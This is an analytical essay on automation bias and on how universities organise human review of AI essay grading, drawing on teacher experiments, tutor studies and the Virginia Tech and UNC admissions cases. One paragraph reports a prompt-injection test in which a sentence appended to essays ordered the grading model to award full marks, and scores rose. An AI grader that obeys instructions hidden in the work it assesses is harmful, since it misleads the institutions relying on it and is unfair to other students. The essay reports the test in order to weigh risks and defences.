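The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system failed to flag. If a university used software to pick out essays for rereading, lecturers might assume that the others were fine and overlook mistakes in their grades.

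Software can affect a student's mark even when it doesn't assign one. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes an experiment in which teachers judged student writing alongside a report from an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote. A high estimate, particularly with passages highlighted in red, made teachers say they would be more likely to require revisions or ask the student to explain how she wrote the text. The experiment recorded what teachers said they would do, so their behaviour with real students might differ.

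Some deference is reasonable. A lecturer who thinks an essay deserves 70 may be right to settle on 67 if an experienced colleague gives it 62, since the colleague may have seen a weakness she missed. To show that reviewers defer too much, researchers need to give them a wrong grade that they have the means to recognize as wrong. To separate automation bias from anchoring, researchers also need to tell some reviewers that this grade came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

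### The Greek teachers' experiment

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 working schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in her own subject, with a checklist showing which of its five elements were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four correct elements, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then gave the mark she thought the work deserved, from 0 to 10.

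The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0. Because the measure ignores direction, a 6 and a 10 both count as a gap of 2 when the work deserves 8. The average gaps were:

| | 5 from a colleague | 5 from an AI | Raw difference | Regression estimate (95% confidence interval) |
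|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth 8 (harsh mark) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Work worth 2 (lenient mark) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The paper's headline result is a 22% larger gap for harsh marks when teachers thought the mark came from an AI. That figure is the regression estimate divided by the average gap when the mark carried a colleague's name (0.300 ÷ 1.384). The raw difference is only 14% (0.200 ÷ 1.384). The regression compares teachers in the same county and subject area, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, experience and how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. Since the researchers assigned the labels at random, both figures estimate the same effect, and the adjustment allows for chance differences between the groups. The confidence interval contains both figures, so the data don't show whether the true effect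 is nearer 14% or 22%.

If every teacher had either kept the 5 or changed it to the fair mark, an average gap of 1.384 would mean that 46% kept a colleague's harsh mark, and a gap of 1.584 would mean that 53% kept the AI's. Teachers could also choose a 6 or a 7, so these percentages only illustrate the averages.

For lenient marks, the label made no statistically detectable difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. Goulas and colleagues did, however, test whether the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, and found that it did. They write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", which is true only when comparing marks labelled as the AI's with marks labelled as a colleague's. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the 5 was too lenient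 than when it was too harsh, perhaps because they disliked giving anyone a 2.

The effect of the AI label was small compared with the gap that remained under both labels. Teachers who believed they were correcting a colleague still ended up 1.4 marks away from the score they could have read off the checklist. Anchoring is a natural explanation, but the experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a 5. Some teachers might have given less than 8 anyway, for instance because they thought the missing element mattered more than the others.

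### Distrust without correction

When the teachers believed the grader was an AI, they rated it lower on ability, fairness and other qualities, yet they let its harsh marks stand more often. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade. In an interview reported in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called this contradiction between the teachers' views and their behaviour the most surprising finding.

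The paper's explanation is that harshness made the AI seem competent and responsible, so teachers deferred to it, but this is hard to reconcile with how they rated the grader's ability. The analysis behind the explanation multiplies how much the AI label changed those ratings by how strongly higher ratings went with larger gaps, and the product was positive, at 0.218 of a mark. If the AI label lowered the ratings, as the paper reports elsewhere, the product can be positive only if teachers with a lower opinion of the grader had larger gaps, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The teachers also gave their ratings after marking the work, so the ratings could partly be justifications for their marking.

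Another possible explanation is that teachers noticed the error but didn't feel entitled to correct it. A teacher who sees a colleague's harsh 5 may think of strict colleagues she has known and feel free to disagree. If the 5 comes from an AI, she may suspect that the system applies some official standard she hasn't seen. The experiment can't show whether this happened, but the checklist made the error so easy to find that a failure to notice it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

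The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether these groups differ from other teachers. A university therefore has little reason to either prefer or exclude its most technically confident lecturers as reviewers.

### What the Greek result can support

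The researchers registered the experiment in advance, which normally makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. However, the public part of the registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh or lenient marks. The researchers may therefore have added the contrast between them later. The result for harsh marks would survive a simple correction for having tested two scenarios. If the label had no effect, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large would be 0.3%, or 0.6% after doubling.

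The teachers each marked one short exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes. They knew that no student's grade depended on it, and they had no experience of the supposed AI being right or wrong. A lecturer who has used a model for a term would have seen some of its mistakes and might trust it less, or might have stopped checking because it was usually right. The checklist, with the exercise's merits already ticked, also removed most of the work of marking. A reviewer reading an essay has to find an error before she can decide whether to overrule the grade. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make people either rely more on AI or judge more independently.

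Even so, if the Greek result holds for essays, reviewers who know that a machine gave a mark will be less likely to raise it when it is too low. Students tend to complain about such marks, and language models undermarked First-class work in the psychology study described earlier. The Greek result also gives some support to Citron's claim that hearing officers presume the computer is right. However, a student who complains can point to specific passages to argue for a higher mark, and the Greek teachers heard no such arguments.

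Two further trials could fill some of the gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare those who see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short reason. Comparing the first group with the other two would show how much a suggested mark changes teachers' grading. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers real handwritten student work, and to give some of those teachers a chatbot designed to be systematically fair or harsh. Neither trial's results seem to have been published yet.

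### Reviewers who overrule a machine that is right

Reviewers can also fail by changing correct marks. The Greek experiment couldn't detect this, because every suggested mark was wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, mixed right and wrong suggestions. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether messages praising a student counted as effective praise, which recognises effort and not just ability. Participants judged 20 messages in each round, sometimes with a verdict from the language model GPT-4 beside each one. The researchers chose the messages so that the model was right about 16 and wrong about 4.

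| Share of messages judged correctly | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI verdict | Online participants alone | Online participants with AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| All messages | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

The top row, calculated from the study's other figures, implies that the tutors overruled about a fifth of the correct verdicts and the online participants about an eighth. The tutors also rejected somewhat more of the wrong verdicts, but there were fewer of these than correct ones, so overruling more often gained them almost nothing overall. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have got by accepting every verdict.

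This supports Huq's view that human review can add mistakes. Still, participants spent only six or seven seconds on a message when they saw the verdict alone, and the tutors were 22 on average, so few could have had long tutoring experience. What counts as effective praise is also partly a matter of opinion. Two senior tutors and a researcher decided the right answers, and the senior tutors had sometimes disagreed, so a tutor who overruled a "correct" verdict may have had a defensible view.

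When the model gave written reasons, participants were more likely to follow its wrong verdicts, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Tutors accepted 75% of wrong verdicts that came with written reasons, compared with 66% of those without. A language model can generate a plausible explanation for a wrong mark as easily as for a right one, so the reasons attached to a mark of 69 may make a lecturer less likely to question it.

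*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that when medical teachers disagreed with an AI about the kind of thinking an exam question required, the teachers were right only 29.4% of the time. A low figure can arise even when reviewers are careful and open to correction, if they are less accurate than the machine. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time and a machine 80%, on questions with two possible answers, and they judge independently. They disagree on 38% of questions. The reviewer is right and the machine wrong on 14% of all questions, which is 37% of the disagreements.

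Whether human review improves results depends partly on how accurate the machine already is. Its accuracy is hard to establish for essays because machine grades are usually judged against human marks.

### Effort, attitudes and errors that need understanding

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with definite answers. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but in fact prepared by the researchers. Participants judged whether each figure was correct, and the researchers scored them on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

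The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about what counted as a company's emissions. With four errors among the scored tables, each percentage rests on very few examples. The pattern is still plausible, and it matters for marking. A reviewer can easily see that a program has added up nine rubric scores wrongly, but needs much more understanding to see that it has mistaken a summary of other historians' views for the student's own argument.

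Participants judged correctly about two-thirds of the time. Someone who accepted every figure would have been right on three of the seven tables (43%), so participants did much better than the supposed machine output. Chen and colleagues' participants did worse than their AI, but that AI was right far more often than the supposed machine output in this study.

Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to say it was wrong. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy didn't fall. For a student with a wrong mark, missed errors matter more than overall accuracy. A marking system that lets a lecturer accept a 69 with one click but makes her write a paragraph to change it could discourage her from correcting it, even if the department's marks were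 no less accurate on average.

Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the best tenth of participants. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts against the idea that a few early mistakes will make reviewers more careful.

Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey of their attitudes a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. In the Greek experiment, teachers who distrusted AI deferred to it anyway. Both results can hold because the studies made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, whereas the Greek experiment compared similar groups of teachers who saw different labels. Sceptical teachers might therefore catch more errors than enthusiastic ones and still correct an AI less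 readily than they would a colleague.

### Warnings and lasting effects

One simple response is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether a tissue sample was diseased based on whether it had more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and made the same kind of mistake each time. They then classified another 25 samples alone.

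In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some were told nothing about its accuracy. The two descriptions are equivalent, but those told the error rate were less likely to follow wrong advice. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias reduced this repetition. In the third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

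That evidence suggests that telling lecturers "the system agrees with human markers 80% of the time" is less useful than telling them it disagrees 20% of the time. The size of any benefit for marking is unknown, because the task in the experiment, deciding which colour is more common, is far simpler than judging an argument. Earlier research by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute discuss, found that telling people about an AI's accuracy made them less likely to accept its advice, but that it made no difference whether the figure described successes or errors.

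A lecturer who has reviewed a model's marks for a year may start to repeat its mistakes even when she works alone, for example by giving fewer very high marks. She could also lose some of her skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it, but they caution that research on such effects is at an early stage. If something similar happens with marking, universities that use lecturers only as reviewers will gradually make them worse at the job.

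### Whether weak review is worse than none

A defender of human review could accept all of this and say that an imperfect check is still better than no check. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, disagrees. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, and argued as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
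2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures governments and the public, so governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with their underlying problems.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can point to the person who was supposed to catch the error.
5. So the policies help to legitimise flawed systems and weaken accountability for them.

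Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

Whether human review helps students depends on what the university would do without it. If the university is going to use the model anyway, even a weak reviewer will probably help some students. But if it would never have let a model mark essays alone, the promise of review is what makes the model acceptable. A lecturer who spends two minutes reviewing the model's mark on each of sixty essays finishes in two hours instead of twenty. The department saves this time mostly because she reads less, which also makes her likely to miss errors.

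Green's second premise is stronger than some of the evidence supports. The Greek teachers corrected roughly half of a three-mark error on average, and Beck and colleagues' participants found most of the simple mistakes. People's performance varies with the task and the time they have, which is a reason to test a particular form of review before relying on it. Green also calls for such tests.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to prove, since nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human oversight. England's 2020 grading partly fits the claim, because Ofqual defended the grades by pointing to the people involved. But with no exams to mark, Ofqual would probably have used its model anyway.

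Review also has purposes other than accuracy. Even a reviewer who rarely improves the marks can listen to the student, explain the standard and consider facts the software never received. Green's evidence doesn't show that these things are worthless, but they are worth much less if the reviewer has settled on a mark of 69 before hearing the student.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, in this case the reviewer, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

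One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Automation had given them little practice at this, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that explaining the crash only by those mistakes leaves out the people who designed the system and decided how pilots would work with it.

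A teaching assistant with 90 essays to grade could be in a similar position. Suppose the department buys a marking program, allows two minutes per essay and requires the assistant to approve every mark. If a student proves that the program ignored half of her essay, the department can say the assistant should have noticed. The assistant is formally responsible, but he didn't choose the program or the time limit and may not have had a realistic chance of finding the error.

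In agency laundering, a decision-maker blames the algorithm, whereas blaming the operator puts responsibility on the person who approved its output. A department could do both by telling the student that the system produced the mark and telling the assistant that he approved it. It would not mention to either of them whoever bought the program and set the workload.

Some reviewers do deserve blame. A lecturer who approves sixty essays in ten minutes could usually have taken longer, refused to sign or told the department that she hadn't read them, whereas pilots in an emergency have only minutes or seconds. If she also chose the model and wrote its instructions, she had far more control than Elish's operators. Excusing her because people are prone to automation bias would leave students with nobody to hold responsible.

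Elish's argument is compatible with blaming the operator, or several people at once. How much blame a reviewer deserves depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to reach a different mark. A student who wants her 69 reconsidered needs a reviewer with all three. If the assistant reviewing her essay has two minutes and can't change the program's mark, disciplining him afterwards won't get it read.

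## Ways to organise human review

A reviewer's time, information and authority depend partly on when the university brings her in. She may read a student's history essay before the grading program marks it, afterwards, or only if the program flags it or the student complains. Each arrangement leaves different work to people and lets different mistakes through.

| Arrangement | Does a person read every essay? | What leads to a second look? | Wrong marks likely to survive |
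|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks first, a person checks | Yes, if she has time | The checker's own doubts | Marks that look plausible |
| A person marks first, AI checks | Yes | A gap between the two marks | Marks on which both make the same mistake |
| AI selects essays for human marking | No | The selection rule | Marks the AI has no doubts about |
| A person re-marks on request | No | A complaint | Marks of students who don't complain |

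OPRAISE, the project behind the psychology study of machine marking, describes three scenarios. In "quality assurance", a person and an AI mark separately, and a large difference between their marks leads to a review. As a "marking assistant", the AI sorts or ranks work, for example by how uncertain its mark is. As a "primary marker", the AI marks everything, and people review a sample or the overall spread of marks. The project considers the last scenario acceptable only if the systems improve, and its advisory board wanted people to keep the final say over marks in all three.

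### Virginia Tech's admissions essays

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, uses AI to check the scores people give to the four short essays each applicant writes. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people with a language model. A second person now reads an essay only if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

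Virginia Tech had received a record 57,622 applications the year before, for about 7,000 places. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the university was notifying applicants later and later despite having 200 essay readers. University researchers led by the psychologist Louis Hickman developed the model and trained it on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, they also tested it for accuracy and fairness.

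The invented scores below show how the rule works. "Deserved" means the score that a panel of experienced readers would agree on.

| Essay | Deserved | Human | AI | Gap | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, underrated by a tired reader | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Unusual, underrated by a tired reader | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |
| Unusual, scored correctly | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Polished but empty, overrated | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | No |

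The two underrated essays deserve the same score and received the same score from a human reader, but the AI's score causes only one of them to be read again. The AI's score also triggers a second reading of the only essay in the table that a human scored correctly. If a reader had given the conventional essay a 7, the gap would have been exactly two points and nobody would have read it again.

Virginia Tech says that the AI only confirms human scores and that admissions staff make every final decision. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge, adds that people get tired and have bad days, whereas the AI is consistent. He is right that the model can't reject anyone. The two-point threshold is also stricter than the old four-point one, under which human scores of 6 and 9 would not have brought in a third reader.

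But flagging scores for a second reading also influences the results, and it may not affect all writers equally. In *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, a Bulgarian news report from Dnes.bg, the data journalist Meredith Broussard argues that AI scoring rewards predictable essays. If that is true of Virginia Tech's model, an unusual essay will tend to get a second reader only if the first reader liked it. Second readings would then do more to lower high scores for unusual essays than to raise low ones. I don't know whether the model has this bias, but the university could find out by comparing how often second readers raise and lower scores.

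The old system also gave each applicant a second human opinion, even when it didn't trigger a third. If the university averaged the two scores, an essay with a 6 and a 9 got 7.5. Under the new system, a 6 that the AI confirms may stay a 6. Virginia Tech's announcements don't explain how it combines scores, or whether readers can see the AI's score before giving their own. The order matters because readers who see the AI's score first may anchor on it.

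Few results are available from the first cycle. Before it ended, Espinoza said that the AI had saved about 8,000 hours and that applicants would hear about a month earlier than usual. Last year's applicants wrote about 230,000 essays. At two minutes each, one human reading of every essay would take about 7,700 hours, so the saving seems to be mostly the time that the dropped reading would have taken. It doesn't measure the quality of the scores. Virginia Tech doesn't appear to have published how often the human and AI scores differed or how often a second reader changed the result.

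### North Carolina's undisclosed scores

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) used AI scores for longer and told applicants less. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) cites an internal document showing that software scored the writing quality of application essays. It also cites the contract, which the student newspaper obtained later, showing that UNC had used the software since 2019, over five admissions cycles. The software was Project Essay Grade, the commercial descendant of the program Ellis Page began in the 1960s.

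At UNC, the software gave each essay a score from one to four for its writing. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said this let evaluators spend more time reading for content and made the scoring more consistent. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it probably meant there was no human score to compare with the software's writing score. At Virginia Tech, if the AI gave an essay 4 and a person gave it 9, someone would read the essay again. A UNC evaluator reading for content might have had no reason to question a mistaken two out of four for writing.

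Applicants and parents complained after the newspaper's report. UNC responded that it had no legal obligation to require or read essays, according to EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays*. It then updated its website to say that AI programs supply "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application.

It has since stopped the scoring. According to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), a spokesperson said the ratings had become less useful because so many applicants now use AI writing tools. If nearly everyone's grammar is good, a grammar score can't tell applicants apart. Virginia Tech could run into a similar problem, because its researchers trained the model on the essays of earlier applicants, who may have written differently.

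Virginia Tech announced its system before applicants used it, so they could consider this when deciding where to apply. UNC's applicants apparently couldn't do so for five admissions cycles. But Virginia Tech's disclosure didn't give applicants a way to challenge a score. Both universities promise, in similar terms, that people make the final decision.

Software can also influence a reader without giving a score. Syracuse University's AI will review transcripts first and attach a short summary to each application, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out facts such as an illness or a parent's death. For the applicant whose grades fell when her father was ill, a summary could make sure that a hurried reader notices the illness. If the summary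 omits it, the reader may be less likely to find it than if there were no summary and the reader had to read the letter.

### Errors that both readers make

We can compare Virginia Tech's old and new systems using invented error rates. Suppose 10,000 essays each get two scores, and every reader, human or AI, is wrong on 10% of essays. When one score is right and the other wrong, the gap is big enough to bring in another person, whose score is final. When both are wrong, they are wrong in the same way, so nobody notices.

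If the errors are independent, both scores are wrong on 100 essays (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), and exactly one is wrong on 1,800 (10,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A person settles those 1,800 and gets 180 wrong, so 280 errors remain in total. The result is the same whether a person or an AI gives the second score.

Graders' errors are rarely independent, because some essays are hard for everyone to judge. Suppose two human graders share 200 errors, while a human grader and the AI share 400, perhaps because the AI was trained on human scores.

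| | Both wrong | Sent to another person | Settled wrongly | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, independent errors | 100 | 1,800 | 180 | 280 |
| Two people, correlated errors | 200 | 1,600 | 160 | 360 |
| A person and an AI, correlated errors | 400 | 1,200 | 120 | 520 |

The AI and a person are equally accurate in every row, but in the last one the AI leaves 160 more errors than a second person would. The AI might also share fewer errors with human readers than they share with each other, for example if people get tired of the same kind of essay and the AI doesn't. If the numbers of shared errors were swapped, the AI would leave 360 errors and a second person would leave 520. A university can't tell which case it is in from the model's accuracy alone.

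The number of disagreements can also mislead. The system with the most remaining errors sends the fewest essays to another person, 1,200 instead of 1,600. An admissions office might take this as evidence that the AI and its readers work well together.

The calculation probably understates the errors in both systems, because the person who settles a disagreement would probably be wrong more often on essays that had already misled someone. It also leaves out cost. The two-person system needs 21,600 human readings, while the system with the AI needs 11,200. The university could spend some of the savings on having another person read a random sample of the 8,800 essays on which the person and the AI agreed. In a sample of 1,000, about 45 would have a shared error. Finding those would correct few of the 400 shared errors, but it would show the university that such errors were occurring.

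### When the AI marks first

A checker who starts from the AI's mark has to find a reason to change it. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 American schoolteachers tried this with their own classes. They liked the speed of the AI's written comments but distrusted its scores. One teacher set a test out of 10 and found that the AI had marked some pupils out of 20. Another saw it take points off for things that weren't in the rubric. These mistakes were easy to see, but a 69 that should have been a 72 would be harder to notice.

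Another teacher's pupils were confused when warm comments came with a low score, and asked her whether the grade was accurate. They could get an answer because she had the power to change the grade.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on a carefully designed version of this arrangement, a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants on an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. Students drafted two assignments and revised each one after getting feedback. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly chose which teaching assistants would use FeedbackWriter, an AI program that suggests feedback, and which would work without AI. The groups switched for the second.

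For each item in the rubric, FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the requirement and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the judgement. The box for the final comment stays empty until she inserts the AI's draft, inserts a comment from an earlier year or writes her own, so students see the AI's text only if she chooses to send it.

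Students whose assistants used FeedbackWriter raised their essay scores by 23 percentage points between drafts, compared with 17 for the others. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated the benefit at about five points, or half a standard deviation. But the two groups did about equally well on a later test of the economics, and the assistants saved no time.

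One weakness is that a language model scored the essays, using the same method that FeedbackWriter uses to judge them. If the model applies a requirement wrongly, its suggestions could lead students to make the same mistake, and it would then give them higher scores for it. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays, and 84.6% of her judgements matched the model's. The scores were therefore probably not meaningless, but the measured benefit may still be inflated.

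The assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements, so they were not approving everything. But if the AI was wrong on 15.4% of judgements, as the expert's check suggests, then even if every override was correct, the assistants missed errors in at least 4.1% of judgements, more than a quarter of the AI's errors. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of essays and only one expert did the checking.

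On first drafts, assistants overrode 4.74 of the AI's judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.67 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. Each assistant used the AI for only one assignment, so the drop can't be due to people getting bored with checking, but the second group may have checked less carefully.

These reviewers were also better prepared than most. All had earned an A or A+ in the course, taken a semester of training in giving feedback and met weekly to agree on standards. They told interviewers that they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. The trial tested the empty boxes, the rubrics and the training together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. A department that gave similar software to untrained assistants with two minutes per essay shouldn't expect the same results.

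### Letting software choose what people read

Universities can save more time if people read only some of the essays. Karjus and colleagues suggest two ways to use AI in Estonia's national essay exams, where two people now mark each upper secondary essay. The first is to replace one marker with a machine and have a human moderator resolve large differences, much as Virginia Tech does. The second is to have AI screen the essays first so that people can concentrate on those that are borderline or have conflicting scores. In both, they want people to write the rubric, choose and monitor the models, and determine the final grades.

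Screening works only if the machine is uncertain about the essays it gets wrong. OPRAISE's figures give some reason to doubt that it is. Its three models all gave the same degree class to 56 of every 100 assignments. Suppose a university accepted the machine's class for those 56 and had people mark the other 44. Across the whole study, the models' averaged marks gave a different class from the human mark on about 56 in 100 assignments. Even if these included all 44 that people would now mark, at least 12 of the 56 unread assignments would have a different class from the one a person gave them. The human marks may be wrong in some of these cases, but no one would read the assignments to find out.

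Students can also exploit a system in which nobody reads most essays. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to the end of 100 essays ordering the model to award full marks. Scores rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least two. Developers are working on defences, and anyone who read the essays would notice the sentence. But a system that selects essays for human review might treat a doctored essay as a clear success and not send it to a reviewer.

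### Re-marking on request

If a person reads an essay only when a student asks, how well the arrangement works depends on which students ask. Appeals in Estonia's exam suggest that such requests can be useful even when two people have already marked the work. Students made 69 appeals in 2023, of which 51% led to a higher score, and 96 in 2024, of which 60% did, so about 93 students received higher marks over the two years.

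Only about 1% of candidates appealed, so there could be many more wrong marks among the other 99%. The share of wrong marks in that group is probably lower than the half found among appeals, because students with good grounds are probably more likely to appeal. Huq's worry about unequal appeals also applies here.

Re-marking on request adds most to students' agency when people were least involved in the original marking. If only a model marked the history essay, the re-marker is the first person to consider the student's argument. The re-marker should read the essay without seeing the model's mark of 69, then read the student's objection, and be free to give 72 without asking anyone's permission. Re-marking works well alongside any of the other arrangements, because students can request it however their first mark was decided.

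### Measures that could make review work better

Hiding the AI's mark until the reviewer has recorded her own is the most direct protection against anchoring. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were no slower, but they were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so they were also less likely to benefit from good advice. For essays, a university could keep both marks and send the essay to another marker when they differ widely, so that the reviewer doesn't have to choose between her judgement and the machine's.

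Hiding the AI's mark fits a system like Virginia Tech's, where a person scores every essay anyway. It is harder to combine with AI marking meant to save time, because the reviewer has to mark the whole essay before she sees the AI's suggestion. FeedbackWriter is a compromise, since it leaves the comment boxes empty but shows the AI's judgement on each requirement from the start.

A department could also plant errors, for example by giving a lecturer 400 machine marks, 20 of which it had deliberately made wrong. If she corrected eight, it would know that she catches about 40% of errors of that size. English exam boards do something similar when they give examiners some scripts that senior examiners have already marked, without saying which ones. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed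 it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. However, in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a run of early mistakes didn't make people more careful. I would therefore use planted errors mainly to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The department would have to correct every planted error before releasing the marks, and should tell lecturers that it plants them.

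Records of overrides take less work to keep, because software can log them automatically. They would also help a student show that nobody had considered her work. But FeedbackWriter's override rate of 11.3% doesn't show which overrides were right. To interpret the rate, a department needs to have some of the same essays re-marked independently. Setting a target for overrides would only encourage people to change correct marks.

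Reviewers also need enough time. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people anchored less on an AI's wrong suggestions when they had longer to decide. The Michigan assistants spent about as long with FeedbackWriter as without it, which may partly explain why they overrode it as often as they did. A university that counts on review taking a tenth of the time of marking has little reason to expect as many overrides. Reviewers' authority to make changes is harder to study in a trial like Michigan's, because every assistant could change anything. In a department, the simplest test is whether a junior marker can change a 69 to a 72 without writing to the head of the course.

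Disclosure helps students most if it describes the arrangement for human review as well as the software. The student with the 69 would learn very little from "We use AI to support marking". She would learn more from "a lecturer gave your essay 69 before seeing the AI's mark, which was 67", because she would then know that someone had read it. At Michigan, students knew that their assistants used AI but not which comments it had suggested, and the researchers didn't ask them what they thought of this. The UNC and Virginia Tech cases show that universities can disclose early or late, but they didn't test how disclosure affects students.

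A university could also let students choose human marking. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) reports that the University of California and the University of Southern California use only human readers, but this helps an applicant who objects to AI only if she wants to study there and can get in. Virginia Tech could offer the choice itself. If one applicant in twenty asked for two human readers, the extra readings would take about 380 of the 8,000 hours it says it has saved. Applicants might worry that asking would count against them, so the university should hide the request from the people who score the essays. The choice would be unfair if human readers were more generous than the AI, because applicants who knew this would gain an advantage.

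### Testing the arrangement where people will use it

OPRAISE recommends that each university test the system it is considering on its own assignments, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The models in its study were much more accurate at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, so a good result at one university is weak evidence that a model will work well at another. Karjus and colleagues make a similar proposal for Estonia, in which experts would mark a set of essays and use them to choose the best model for each part of the rubric.

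Tests of AI grading usually measure the model alone, but a university also needs to test how well people work with it. The university could have experienced markers agree on a mark for each of 200 old essays, then randomly assign lecturers to mark the essays without AI, with the AI's mark visible, or with the AI's mark hidden until the end. This would show how many errors remain under each arrangement and how long marking takes. It wouldn't show how lecturers behave in June when they have another 300 scripts to mark, so the university would have to repeat part of the test during real marking.

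Repeating the test requires people who can still mark well without the AI. OPRAISE warns that once a university has moved staff and money elsewhere, it may struggle to collect good human marks or return to human marking. UNC could drop its software easily because human evaluators were still reading the applications. A department that had stopped employing markers would find this much harder, even if its tests showed that the AI's marks were wrong.
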